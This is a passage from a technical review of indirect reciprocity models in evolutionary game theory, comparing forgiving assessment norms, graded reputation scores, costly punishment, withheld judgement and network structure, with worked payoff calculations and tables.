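Discriminators keep defectors out by a wide margin, but they earn only 0.001 more than unconditional cooperators. They save a little by refusing the few people they consider bad and lose almost as much through their slightly worse reputations. At these error rates, the advantage disappears when the benefit exceeds about 13 times the cost. Even below that, it is so small that the number of unconditional cooperators in a finite population would change mostly by chance. The model assumes an infinite population, where even a tiny advantage eventually decides the outcome.

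The 90% helper does better than both. Most observers who see it refuse once also see it help, so it saves a tenth of the cost of helping while 98% of the population still considers it good. Michel-Mata and colleagues found that players who help at random between 80% and 100% of the time can invade a population in which everyone looks twice and forgives once. A mixture that also contains some strict discriminators, who withhold help after seeing a single refusal, can resist them. Under Scoring, such a mixture also evolved when both kinds of discriminator were available, and its cooperation rate was 99.5%.

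Forgiving once does not help a population escape from defection. Under Stern Judging, a lone discriminator that looks twice regards 62% of the defectors around it as good, compared with half if it looks once. It therefore gives more away and gets nothing back. In a contest with defectors alone, at b = 5 and c = 1, discriminators that look twice must start at about 46% of the population under Stern Judging but only 11% under Scoring. They can identify defectors more easily under Scoring because a refusal earns a good mark only by error.

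### How much should an observer look at?

Michel-Mata and colleagues let observers with the same threshold q compete while using different numbers of acts, up to ten. The population usually evolved to use the smallest number available above one, which was two when q = 1/2, even though looking at more acts gives a more accurate picture and observers could do so without penalty. Larger numbers evolved only when errors were frequent or the benefit was high compared with the cost.

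Better-informed observers cooperate more reliably with each other, but they are also more forgiving towards players who see less. A player who considers only two acts can occasionally refuse to help them without losing its good reputation, and each time it keeps the payoff it would have given up by helping. At moderate error rates, this gain outweighs the advantage of more accurate judgement.

The researchers also fixed the number of acts and let the threshold evolve. More forgiving thresholds evolved when errors were common or when helpers gave up little compared with the benefit they provided, and stricter ones evolved in the opposite conditions. When both the number of acts and the threshold evolved, "look twice, forgive once" usually survived alongside a stricter rule that used more acts. With tolerant judging, populations of discriminators still cooperated more than 97.5% of the time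 when some people used one norm and the rest used another.

Another approach is to infer a player's type instead of counting its good acts. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025), a player uses everything it has observed to estimate whether another player is selfish, altruistic or a reciprocator like itself. In groups of ten where nobody met the same partner twice and everybody saw every encounter, such players identified each other's types from few observations. However, they need a model of how each type behaves, which is far more demanding than remembering two acts.

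Forgiving rules can also combine different kinds of evidence. *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) considers people who know their neighbours' latest acts first hand and everyone's public reputation. The strategies that produced the most cooperation ignored whichever piece of information was unfavourable, so a neighbour who had just refused someone could still get help because of a good public reputation. Forgiving bad behaviour known first hand usually mattered more than forgiving a bad public reputation. The model supports using a second piece of evidence, but because all its reputations are public, it doesn't test whether this prevents private disagreements from spreading.

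Where reputations are public, strictness can be necessary. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied groups of three who could contribute to a common pot. They identified 128 pairs of norms and strategies that stayed stable even when cooperation brought little gain. In all of them, good players contribute if both partners are good and refuse if exactly one is bad. Everyone shares the same opinion of the bad partner, so the refusal doesn't start a conflict. But 12 of the 128 pairs also have a second stable state in which almost everyone has a bad reputation, and the population can fall into it if enough players have bad reputations.

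### Reputations with more than two values

Observers can keep a running score instead of taking a new sample of several acts each time. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) applied this to the leading eight in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*. Each player gives every other player a whole-number score from −5 to 5. The score rises by one for an act judged good under the norm and falls by one for an act judged bad, but never goes beyond these limits. Anyone with a score of 0 or more counts as good.

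Everyone starts at 0, where a single bad mark makes a person bad, but someone who has reached 5 becomes bad only after six more bad marks than good ones. If observers misread 5% of acts, a person who always helps good recipients will have a bad name with a given observer only about once in 47 million observations, and one who always refuses them will have a good name about once in 2.5 million.

With only three scores, −1, 0 and 1, and 2% errors, the same calculation gives a 0.04% chance that a constant helper is judged bad and a 2% chance that a constant refuser is judged good. The helper's chance is the same as under "look twice, forgive once", and the refuser's is half as high. A running score is therefore more accurate, and the observer doesn't have to look at two acts at a time.

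Scores also help people recover from disagreements. With scores from −3 to 3 and no further errors, a population recovered from a single disagreement in about one encounter per member under four of the norms and 1.3 per member under the others. Under Stern Judging, a group of 50 needed about 65 encounters, compared with about 175 when reputations have only two values. In large groups, people usually settled the disagreement before anyone refused help because of it.

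The researchers then repeated Hilbe and colleagues' contests between each norm and the two unconditional strategies, with the same benefit, cost and 5% error rate. The table shows how much of the time each norm prevailed:

| Norm | Good or bad only | Scores from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | 30% | over 80% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | 89% | over 80% |
| L7, Staying | 24% | over 80% |
| L8, Judging | 50% | almost 70% |
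| L3 to L6, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging | 0.5% or less | still low |

Cooperation reached almost 90% under Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying, and it remained above 80% when the error rate rose to 10%. Judging did less well at that error rate, with a minimum of 60% according to the paper's results but 50% according to a figure caption.

For Standing, random forgiveness had the opposite effect and let defection prevail more often. Finer scores helped followers of the norm recognise defectors, so followers wasted less help on them and could return after defectors had taken over. But finer scores did not remove the weakness that followers and unconditional cooperators did almost equally well against each other.

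L3 to L6 still failed because defectors can earn good marks by refusing each other, and adding up those marks more carefully doesn't help. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues conclude that when information is private and noisy, a norm must not be "gullible" in this way. Only four of the leading eight, those in the upper rows, meet this requirement.

The four successful norms produced the most cooperation with an intermediate number of scores, fewer than the 11 in the main simulations. With too many scores, observers take too long to withdraw a good reputation and give more help to defectors. Too few can also be harmful. When Consistent Standing went from two values to three, the share of time in which it prevailed fell from 89% to 46%. The dividing line between good and bad mattered much less, and moving it anywhere from −2 to 4 barely changed the results.

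### Part-time helpers

Besides followers of the norm, the contests with scores included only players who always helped and players who never did. A player who sometimes refuses could do better than any of them.

Suppose everyone in a large population follows one of the four successful norms, nearly everyone has a good reputation, and observers misread 5% of acts. A newcomer that helps only 70% of the time gets a good mark with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, so its score rises more often than it falls. The score stays near the top most of the time, and about 99% of observers regard the newcomer as good. With b = 5 and c = 1, the newcomer earns about 4.25, while the residents earn about 4.00.

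The 90% helper exploited the same weakness in "look twice, forgive once", but gained less than 0.02 there. A long running score is easier to exploit because good marks only have to outnumber bad ones over time. When reputations have only two values, each refusal puts the newcomer's current reputation at risk, and the newcomer earns less than if it always helped. The high cooperation rates depend on leaving part-time helpers out, but scores might still sustain cooperation if stricter rivals keep those helpers in check, as they do in the mixtures that Michel-Mata and colleagues found.

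*Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025) studies a simpler scale, based on how Japanese survey participants judged donors. Reputations are good, neutral or bad. Helping raises the donor's reputation one step and refusing lowers it one, except that refusing a bad recipient leaves it unchanged.

In their model, players could adopt any of the eight rules for whom to help. With b = 3, c = 1, a 2% chance that intended help failed and a 2% rate of random strategy changes, most players came to help both good and neutral recipients, and cooperation approached 100%. With a 5% chance of failure and a 1% rate of random changes, the population instead got stuck on a rule of helping only neutral recipients, and cooperation stayed near one third. The model shows that a gradual scale can work, but it assumes public reputations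 without assessment errors, so it doesn't test whether such a scale can repair private disagreement.

### What each form of forgiveness requires

Observers have the least to do under a tolerant norm, because they need to see only one act and remember whether the person is good or bad. An observer who looks twice must be able to find two past acts for everyone, and the model assumes that this information is always available and free. If the norm depends on the recipient's reputation, the observer also needs an opinion of the recipients of both acts. Looking twice is realistic where people leave records of what they do, but harder in a group that relies on chance sightings.

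A running score can be updated from one act at a time, but each person must remember a number for everyone else. The score also changes slowly. In a group of 50, a person is the donor about once in 50 encounters, so someone with a score of 5 who starts refusing good people keeps a good reputation, and continues to receive help, for roughly 300 encounters. All players must also use the same scale and the same cutoff between good and bad, which the model assumes without explanation.

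### Learning about the recipient as well

Observers can learn more from each act instead of looking at more acts. Kobe University (2026) describes a model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers update their opinions of both the donor and the recipient. Under the most effective rule they describe, observers come to see anyone who receives help as good and anyone who is refused it as bad.

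If Ann refuses Dan under this rule, everyone who sees it marks Dan as bad. They no longer disagree about him, so they will all see the next refusal he meets as justified. Tham's team tested more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were both evolutionarily stable and highly cooperative. In all 61, observers updated the recipient's reputation in some way.

Agreement harms Dan, who may have lost his good reputation only because Ann misread something he did. A second look or a long record would protect him from one person's mistake, but under this rule everyone who sees Ann refuse him adopts her mistaken view. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying.

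## Does it help to withhold help, or to withhold judgement?

With every remedy discussed so far, discriminators still punish people with a bad reputation by refusing to help them. Refusing also saves the donor money, so an observer who doesn't share the donor's opinion of the recipient can easily take it for selfishness.

Donors could avoid this suspicion by paying to punish bad people, since nobody would do that to save money. Alternatively, observers could withhold judgement when a donor meets someone they think is bad, and leave the donor's reputation unchanged. This differs from withholding help, which is the donor's decision.

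### How often do observers misread a justified refusal?

Observers excuse a justified refusal only if they agree with the donor that the recipient is bad. When they disagree, the donor loses reputation. Okada (2020) calls this the dilemma of punishment in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*.

When reputations are private, most justified refusals can run into this problem. In a large population of discriminators who use Simple Standing, with one observer per act and both error rates at 0.02, players regard 83% of each other as good, so they refuse in 17% of encounters. Because the observer's opinion of the recipient is independent of the donor's, the observer thinks the recipient is good in 83% of those refusals. As people come to think better of each other, they refuse less often, but observers misread a larger share of their refusals.

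Refusals are easier to interpret when the population includes defectors, because donors and observers tend to agree about defectors. If 20% of the population are defectors, observers misread about 56% of the discriminators' refusals.

### Would it be better to pay for punishment?

In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) let donors help, refuse, or pay a cost α to make the recipient lose β. They combined the 64 assessment rules that depend on the donor's act and the recipient's reputation with all nine action rules, giving 576 combinations. They assumed that reputations were public and that each player was assigned the wrong reputation with probability μ.

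Only two action rules could keep cooperation stable. Under both, donors help good recipients and either refuse to help bad ones, as ordinary discriminators do, or punish them. Helping nobody was also stable under every assessment rule.

For refusal to be a sufficient sanction, the error rate has to satisfy

1 − 2μ > c/b

The left side measures how reliably a good act leads to a better mark than a bad one, and a good name is worth b. Punishment raises the value of a good name to b + β, because its holder gets help and also avoids the penalty. The condition becomes

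1 − 2μ > max(c, α)/(b + β)

Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation at error rates where refusal no longer can. But a share μ of the population has a bad name at any time, and each encounter with one of them now costs the donor α and the recipient β. Average earnings are (1 − μ)(b − c) with refusal and (1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β) with punishment. The paper's own example uses b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2, which gives:

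| Error rate μ | Earnings if donors refuse bad people | Earnings if donors punish bad people | Stable rule with the highest earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.93 | refuse |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 | refuse |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 | refuse |
| 26% | not stable | 0.09 | punish |
| 30% | not stable | −0.05 | help nobody |
| 40% | not stable | not stable | help nobody |

Punishment is the best option only if the error rate is between 25% and 28.6%. Even there, people earn at most 0.125, compared with 0.75 or more when refusal works. Harsher punishment doesn't widen the range. If β is 2.5 or more, the range disappears, because innocent people with a bad reputation lose more. With the values used elsewhere in this report, b = 5 and c = 1, the same punishment is best only at error rates between 40% and 43%, where reputations are little more accurate than chance.

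A population could still get stuck with punishment when refusing help would serve it better, so Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups, one that refused to help bad people and one that punished them. Individuals could move to the group that earned more, and the more efficient rule quickly replaced the other.

Where donors are supposed to punish, observers can't excuse a donor who merely refuses to help. Refusing is free, so if donors could do it and keep a good reputation, nobody would pay to punish. More generally, any departure from the action rule that saves the donor money has to damage the donor's reputation.

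This principle limits what punishment can do about private disagreement. An observer who thinks well of the recipient sees a punisher harming a good person, which is no easier to excuse than refusing to help. If punishing lowers the actor's payoff more than helping does, observers can approve of punishment whoever the recipient is, so disagreement about the recipient doesn't spread through punishments. But observers then have to condemn help to bad people, so the disagreement spreads through help instead. The reverse is true if helping lowers the actor's payoff more.

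Ohtsuki and colleagues did run some simulations with private opinions. Individual errors could destroy cooperation unless people sampled each other's opinions often enough.

### When does punishment pay?

The narrow range depends on the kind of error. In the 2009 model, errors give innocent people a bad reputation, and donors then give up some of their own payoff to punish them. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (Murase, 2024) added a different error, in which observers mistake a refusal to help for help, and which defectors have good reason to encourage.

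With the same benefit and costs as in the table and 2% assessment errors, refusal sustains cooperation only if fewer than 48% of refusals are mistaken for help. With punishment, the limit is 74%, and people still earn 0.93. Deterring a rarely detected offence takes a heavier penalty, but this reduces the population's earnings only slightly because few people have a bad reputation.

Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared five ways in which public information can fail:

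| What goes wrong | Does cooperation need a higher b/c? | Does punishment help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sees the act, and the donor keeps the old reputation | no | not needed |
| The recipient's reputation is unknown | yes | yes |
| A refusal passes for help | yes | yes |
| The donor gets the wrong mark | yes | no |
| Intended help fails | yes | no |

Punishment works when the failure means that offenders go unnoticed but cooperation stays high. When the failure gives cooperative people bad reputations, punishment can lower earnings below what people would get if nobody helped.

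Kim and Murase left private reputations for future work. Private disagreement seems closest to the failures in the last two rows, because it also gives bad reputations to people who followed the norm. If so, punishment is a poor remedy for private disagreement.

Sasaki and Uchida (2026) find a more favourable result for punishment in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*. In their model, reciprocators who have just received help then help whoever they meet next. Otherwise, they help people with a good reputation and punish people with a bad one. Reciprocators and defectors settle into a stable mixture. Without punishment, reciprocators make up (b − 2c)/(b − c) of this mixture, or 75% when b = 5 and c = 1.

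Adding punishment increases their share. It also raises average earnings if the benefit of helping is high enough and the penalty is large enough relative to the punisher's own loss. The remaining defectors help stabilise the mixture, because unconditional cooperators get a bad name by helping them, and reciprocators then punish those cooperators too.

But Sasaki and Uchida assume public reputations without assessment errors, so nobody gets a bad reputation by mistake. They also compare punishment with a population that contains many defectors, so punishment has more room to improve cooperation. In the 2009 model, discriminators who simply refuse to help people with bad reputations can make up the whole population.

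People seem to punish less when they can rely on reputation. The review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which participants who could use both punishment and reputation punished much less, and directed the remaining punishment at free-riders. Given a choice, they preferred having both options to having reputation alone.

### Which assessment rules survive misread refusals?

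If donors keep refusing to help bad people, observers need rules for judging donors that limit the damage from misreading. Okada searched for such rules in an infinite population with private reputations, using the single-observer approach. In each of four situations, observers could mark the donor as good, mark the donor as bad, leave the donor's reputation unchanged, or reverse it, which gives 4⁴ = 256 rules.

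Discriminators using each rule competed with unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, with both error rates at 1%. A rule succeeded if the population had a stable state with a high rate of cooperation. When the benefit was only 1.2 times the cost, two rules succeeded, and two more joined them at 1.5 times:

| Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Succeeds from b/c of |
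|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | bad | good | good | 1.2 (Simple Standing) |
| good | bad | unchanged | good | 1.2 |
| good | bad | good | unchanged | 1.5 |
| good | bad | unchanged | unchanged | 1.5 (Staying) |

None of these rules condemns help to a bad recipient. Okada concludes that this generosity resolves the dilemma of punishment, although the dilemma concerns refusals, not help. Discriminators inevitably lose some of their reputation when observers misread their refusals, and they can regain it only by helping. Under Stern Judging, observers who disagree with a discriminator about the recipient also condemn the help, and cooperation collapses.

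The same generosity lets unconditional cooperators spread, so the stable state is usually a mixture of discriminators and unconditional cooperators, as in the 2017 simulations of tolerant norms. Okada tested no other rivals, so the conditions might not be sufficient against part-time helpers, for example.

Okada found another group of successful rules when the benefit of helping was at least twice the cost. Under these rules, observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged when the donor refuses to help a good recipient. In one example, observers mark a donor as good for helping anyone and as bad only for refusing to help someone they think is bad. This is nearly the opposite of excusing justified defection, and it fails when reputations are public.

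It can work when they are private because a discriminator no longer loses a good reputation by refusing someone the observer likes. A defector with a bad reputation can't regain a good one by refusing anyone, except through an error. But observers are slow to identify a defector who starts with a good reputation. If they regard 95% of people as good, each must watch the defector refuse an average of about 20 people before marking it as bad. Populations also reach cooperation from fewer starting mixtures under these rules than under the four in the table.

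### When two observers disagree about the recipient

Under Staying, observers judge a donor by the act alone if they think the recipient is good, and withhold judgement if they think the recipient is bad. They never have to decide whether a refusal was justified. People may also be reluctant to decide this, as the title of *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* suggests.

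Suppose Ann thinks Dan is good and Ben thinks he is bad. Both watch Cara, who is the donor, decide whether to help him. Ann judges Cara by what she does, while Ben keeps his previous opinion of her. The result depends on what they thought of Cara before:

| Earlier opinions of Cara | If Cara helps Dan | If Cara refuses Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Both thought she was good | both say good | they disagree |
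| Both thought she was bad | they disagree | both say bad |
| Only Ann thought she was good | they disagree | both say bad |
| Only Ben thought she was good | both say good | they disagree |

Ann and Ben agree whenever her new verdict matches his old opinion. If both already thought well of Cara, a refusal makes them disagree, just as it does under Simple Standing. Withholding judgement therefore doesn't protect a good donor from a misread refusal, because Ann is the one who misreads it, and she doesn't withhold judgement.

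The second row shows both the advantage and the disadvantage of Staying. If Cara is a defector whom both observers think is bad, they still agree about her under Staying when she refuses to help. Under Simple Standing, Ben would mark her as good for refusing someone bad, so he and Ann would disagree about a defector they had both identified. The disadvantage is that when Cara helps, only Ann changes her mind under Staying, whereas both observers would mark Cara as good under Simple Standing.

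If both observers think Dan is good, they both judge Cara by her act, which settles any disagreement about her. If both think he is bad, neither learns anything, and any disagreement continues.

### What happens in a whole population?

These disputed refusals do a lot of damage when opinions are independent. Suppose everyone is a discriminator using Staying, each act has one observer, and both error rates are 0.02. The observer judges the donor only after deciding that the recipient is good. With probability g the donor agrees and tries to help, which earns a good mark with probability 0.96. Otherwise the donor refuses and gets a good mark only by error. So

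g = 0.9608g + 0.02(1 − g)

and goodness is only 34%, the same as under Scoring. Observers ignore all the refusals they would have considered justified, and the refusals they still judge are the ones they consider unjustified.

When everyone watches every act, people largely agree about who is bad, and cooperation under Staying comes close to its maximum, as the analysis of the leading eight showed. But with few observers per act, Staying discriminators need unconditional cooperators around them. This explains why Staying did so well in the 2017 simulations, where an act had about one observer on average. Unconditional cooperators spread, leaving fewer discriminators to misjudge each other and more people whom almost everyone regarded as good.

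The next table compares Staying with Simple Standing, using the equations of Morsky and colleagues with b = 5, c = 1 and both error rates at 0.02. "Private" again means one observer per act.

| | Simple Standing | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness when everyone is a discriminator, public | 96% | 96% |
| Goodness when everyone is a discriminator, private | 83% | 34% |
| Share of discriminators in the stable mixture with unconditional cooperators, private | 22% | 21% |
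| Share of discriminators needed to spread among defectors, public | 21% | 0.5% |
| Share of discriminators needed to spread among defectors, private | 36% | 18% |

In the private mixture under Staying, a rare defector earns 3.87 and everyone else earns 3.88. The figures are the same under Simple Standing, so both norms protect an established mixture about equally well, though each does so only narrowly.

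Staying is much better at helping a population escape from defection, as in the simulations of the leading eight. With public reputations, discriminators can start spreading once they make up about one in 200 of the population. Private reputations remove most of this advantage because discriminators often disagree about who deserves help. Even then, discriminators using Staying need only half the share that Simple Standing requires.

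### Combining withheld judgement with punishment

*Withhold-judgment and punishment promote cooperation in indirect reciprocity under incomplete information* (2020) examined both kinds of withholding in one model. It compared nine second-order norms, some of which let observers leave a donor's reputation unchanged, and gave players the option to punish. It studied how cooperation evolved with public and with private reputations.

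Norms that let observers withhold judgement kept cooperation high, even with private reputations, noise and incomplete information. This agrees with the success of Staying in the 2017 simulations. It also agrees with Okada's search, where three of the four rules that worked at the lower benefits leave a reputation unchanged in at least one situation.

Punishment could increase cooperation, but in some situations it lowered social welfare. Both happen in the 2009 model when the error rate in the example above is 30%. Refusing help can't sustain cooperation at that rate, and everyone earns zero. With punishment, 70% of recipients get help, but the losses from punishment exceed the gains from help, and average earnings fall to −0.05. A high cooperation rate is therefore not enough to show that punishment has made people better off.

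### What do observers lose by withholding judgement?

An observer who withholds judgement learns nothing from the encounter. Defectors can therefore go undetected for longer when more people have a bad name. Under Staying with public reputations, a defector who starts with a good name loses it after an average of about 1.1 refusals if almost everyone else is a discriminator. It takes about two refusals if half the population are defectors, and about nine if 90% are.

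Reputations are eventually more accurate under Staying than under Simple Standing. Once they settle, only 2% of defectors have a good reputation under Staying, however common defectors are. Under Simple Standing, 48% do when defectors make up 90% of the population. Observers who use Staying are slow to identify defectors, but they don't restore a defector's good reputation when they see it refuse to help another defector.

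The models mostly include the accuracy but not the delay, because reputations in them settle before anyone changes strategy. This matters most for the 0.5% figure in the table. When discriminators are that rare, only about 2.5% of people have a good reputation, so observers judge about one act in 40. Discriminators could find each other only if people lived long enough, or changed strategy slowly enough, for these few judgements to accumulate. If people had short lives, discriminators would need to start as a larger share of the population.

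What happens to a reputation while observers aren't judging also matters, as Kim and Murase's first two cases show. If observers miss an act and keep the donor's old reputation, cooperation is no harder to sustain, because each reputation lasts longer, as under Generous Scoring. If the reputation becomes unknown, donors have to treat that person as good, and defectors can benefit. With b = 5 and c = 1, refusing to help then sustains cooperation only if people know the recipient's reputation in more than 20% of encounters.

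Keeping the old reputation is therefore the safer way to withhold judgement, but Kim and Murase note that missed acts are harmless only if reputations are public and people take part for long enough. When reputations are private, different observers miss different acts, and their opinions diverge. Keeping old reputations has a similar effect, because Ann may judge Cara by what she did today while Ben still relies on something he saw long ago.

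In the worst case under Staying, everyone in a group has a bad name. No good recipients are left, so observers never judge anyone again. This state is unstable in Morsky and colleagues' equations, because even a tiny share of people with a good name is enough for reputations to recover. In a small group, however, the last person with a good name could lose it by chance. Nobody would help anyone after that, and no act could restore a reputation.

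## Does it help to interact only with neighbours?

In most of the models so far, anyone can meet anyone. Real people deal mainly with a small circle, and this could affect cooperation in three ways. Playing only with neighbours can keep help among people who return it. Imitating only neighbours slows the spread of a successful defector. Seeing only neighbours' behaviour may give people better information about their partners, but none about anyone else.

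Models differ in what they restrict to neighbours or groups. In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2017), players meet and imitate only their neighbours, but everyone watches every act. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms* (Podder, Righi and Takács, 2021), any two people can meet, but they learn about each other from neighbours and can be limited to imitating neighbours. *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) divides people into separate groups. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, people have a few neighbours whose acts they see first hand and a large population of strangers whom they know only by reputation.

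| Model | Whom people play with | Whom they imitate | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasaki and colleagues | neighbours | neighbours | everyone's acts |
| Podder and colleagues | anyone | neighbours, or anyone | reports from the other person's neighbours, or public reputations |
| Murase and Hilbe | their own group | mostly their own group | acts within their own group |
| Kawakatsu and colleagues | neighbours and strangers | neighbours | neighbours' acts and everyone's public reputation |

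### How a cluster protects itself

Suppose people stand in a ring and each has two neighbours. In every round, each person is the donor once and picks one of the two neighbours at random as the recipient. With b = 5 and c = 1, a neighbour who always helps is worth 2.5 per round. Now put a block of defectors next to a block of people who help each other:

| Position | Earnings if the helpers are unconditional cooperators | Earnings if the helpers are discriminators |
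|---|---|---|
| Helper well inside the block | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Helper at the edge | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Defector at the edge | 2.5 | 0 |
| Defector further away | 0 | 0 |

The unconditional cooperators inside the block do very well, but no defector is close enough to copy them. Only the two people at the border compare themselves with someone of the other type. Each has one helping neighbour, so the defector's payoff is always higher by c, and the block of cooperators shrinks.

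If the helpers are discriminators who know that the defectors are bad, the one at the edge gives the defector nothing and still gets help from the neighbour on the other side. The border then moves the other way. Even two adjacent discriminators surrounded by defectors earn 2.0 each, whereas in a large mixed population they would rarely meet.

This arrangement also helps followers of Simple Standing recognise defectors. In a mixed population of defectors, a lone follower regards half of them as good. On the ring, the nearest defector directs half of its refusals at the follower, who judges them as refusals to help a good person. With 1% errors of each kind, the follower regards that defector as good only about 11% of the time. A small cluster therefore wastes much less help than a lone newcomer in a mixed population.

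### Four norms on a ring

Sasaki and colleagues placed 400 players on a ring and varied the number of neighbours from 2 to 400, where anyone could meet anyone. Players were discriminators, unconditional cooperators or unconditional defectors, in roughly equal numbers at the start. After each generation, players compared their earnings with a random neighbour's and tended to copy that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour had earned more. One in a hundred players then switched strategy at random.

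Observers misjudged 1% of acts, and 1% of intended acts turned into their opposite. The researchers ran the simulations with both public and private reputations.

Without discriminators, cooperation stayed about as rare as random switching would make it. Cooperators did not form clusters, however many neighbours people had. The ring could therefore help cooperation only by changing how well discriminators did.

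The long simulations had 1,000 rounds per generation and b = 15:

| Norm | Cooperation with public reputations | Cooperation with private reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Standing | very high at nearly every number of neighbours | full at every number of neighbours |
| Stern Judging | very high at nearly every number of neighbours | intermediate with two neighbours, almost none otherwise |
| Scoring | highest at about 64 neighbours, then falls to zero | highest at fairly small numbers, then falls |
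| Shunning | intermediate | almost none |

Simple Standing did just as well with 400 neighbours as with two, so its success came from the norm rather than the ring. It did much better here than in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations, where it almost never prevailed, but here errors were rarer and the benefit was three times as large. Discriminators also started as a third of the population, so they didn't have to spread from a single newcomer among defectors.

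Of the norms, Scoring gains most from having few neighbours. On the ring, clusters of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors replaced one another in the usual cycle. In a well-mixed population this cycle can end with defectors everywhere, but on the ring different places were at different stages, so all three strategies survived. Together they produced more cooperation than discriminators did alone, because the unconditional cooperators kept helping.

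### Why the length of a generation matters

Stern Judging did much better in shorter simulations, which had 50 rounds per generation and benefits of up to 5. With private reputations, it reached almost full cooperation if the benefit was high and people had few neighbours. The long simulations used a larger benefit, which should have made cooperation easier, so the difference in benefit can't explain why Stern Judging did worse there.

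This happened because everyone started each generation with a good reputation, and disagreements took time to build up. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas for a crowd of observers apply to a population of discriminators where anyone can meet anyone. With the error rates used on the ring, they give an average goodness of about 75% after ten rounds and 52% after 50. In a generation of 50 rounds, discriminators still benefit from the early agreement, and they earn more than a rare defector if b is at least about 2.3 times c. In a generation of 1,000 rounds, reputations carry almost no information most of the time, and b would have to be about 35 times c, so the benefit of 15 was far too small.

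This calculation applies only when defectors are rare. The simulations were a harder test because defectors began as a third of the population, and Stern Judging failed in densely connected populations even when generations were short.

With two neighbours, Stern Judging maintained some cooperation even in the long simulations, probably because people partly relied on direct experience. Half of a neighbour's choices as a donor concern you. Players in this model always regard themselves as good, so you judge those choices only by whether the neighbour helped you, not by anyone's opinion of a third person. With 64 neighbours, less than 2% of a neighbour's choices concern you. Sasaki and colleagues left analysing reputations in small neighbourhoods to future work.

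### The leading eight with local information

Podder and colleagues studied what happens when people can't consult a public record. They connected people in random networks and repeatedly drew two from the whole population to play, with b = 2 and c = 1. Before acting, each player asked a random neighbour of the other player about that player's reputation. The neighbour had learned of that player's latest act with probability δ and might have misread it. Players could not use their own experience of each other, which let the researchers isolate the effect of other people's reports.

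Followers of one norm competed with unconditional defectors, and a new defector appeared about once every ten time steps. At the end of each time step, players could change strategy by local or global imitation. With local imitation, a player copied the most successful player in the neighbourhood with probability α. With global imitation, players moved towards whichever strategy earned more on average in the whole population.

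When all neighbours learned of every act and nobody misread anything, each of the leading eight kept cooperation very high. Local information was then about as good as public reputation. With less complete information, the norms separated into three groups according to how they treat a bad person who meets another bad person:

| Norms | How a bad person can regain a good name from another bad person | Resistance to missing information, with local imitation |
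|---|---|---|
| Staying, Judging | no way | strongest |
| Standing, Consistent Standing | by helping | intermediate |
| L3 to L6, including Simple Standing and Stern Judging | by helping or refusing, or only by refusing, depending on the norm | weakest |

With local information and global imitation, L3 to L6 failed when fewer than a quarter of a person's neighbours learned of each act. Cooperation rose steeply as that share increased from 25% to 40%, and was nearly complete above 40%. These four norms also failed when defectors made up at least 25% of the initial population with global imitation, or at least 40% with local imitation. The other four norms could recover even when most people started as defectors.

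L3 to L6 failed because defectors could earn good names by refusing to help each other, as in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Standing and Consistent Standing have a different weakness. Their followers help bad people when the followers themselves are in bad standing, so defectors receive some extra help. Followers of Staying and Judging never do this.

Local imitation helped mainly because it slowed the spread of defection. If a defector does well, only a few neighbours can copy them, and people may learn that they are a defector before the strategy spreads further. For Staying and Judging, local imitation raised cooperation by up to 40% when δ was between 0.05 and 0.25. But for the other norms, global imitation was better when information was this scarce. With δ at 0.3, for example, L3 to L6 kept cooperation at 25% to 35% with global imitation, while defectors took over completely with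 local imitation.

The comparison between local and global imitation doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because under the local rule people copy the nearby individual with the highest payoff, while the global rule depends on average payoffs. The main simulations also left out unconditional cooperators, who displaced the followers of Standing and Staying in Hilbe and colleagues' work.

Judging's success is surprising, because under fully private judgement its followers all come to regard each other as bad. In this model, people seem to receive noisy reports of a reputation the norm has already assigned. This is less demanding than having each observer judge the donor by their own opinion of the recipient. The results are therefore better evidence about the effects of missing information than about the effects of disagreements that multiply.

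### Personal experience with neighbours, reputation with strangers

In the June 2026 model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, people play with neighbours a fraction λ of the time and with strangers otherwise. They respond to a neighbour's most recent act towards anyone in the neighbourhood, and to a stranger's public reputation. Observers use Scoring and judge how people treat both neighbours and strangers.

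The researchers tested whether this combination could stop unconditional cooperators from taking over under Scoring, as they normally do. They first considered people who play Tit-for-Tat with neighbours and discriminate by reputation among strangers. A single unconditional cooperator in such a neighbourhood keeps local cooperation going. This gives the cooperator's neighbours good reputations, so strangers help them, but these neighbours don't have to help the many strangers with bad reputations. They therefore earn more than the cooperator if local games are common enough.

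A single defector ends cooperation in its neighbourhood, so everyone there earns nothing from local games. The defector's neighbours can only do better in games with strangers, and these have to be common enough to make up for the lost local earnings.

Both conditions can hold at once if λ is neither too high nor too low. When each person has one neighbour, such a range exists if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2α)(1 − ε)]

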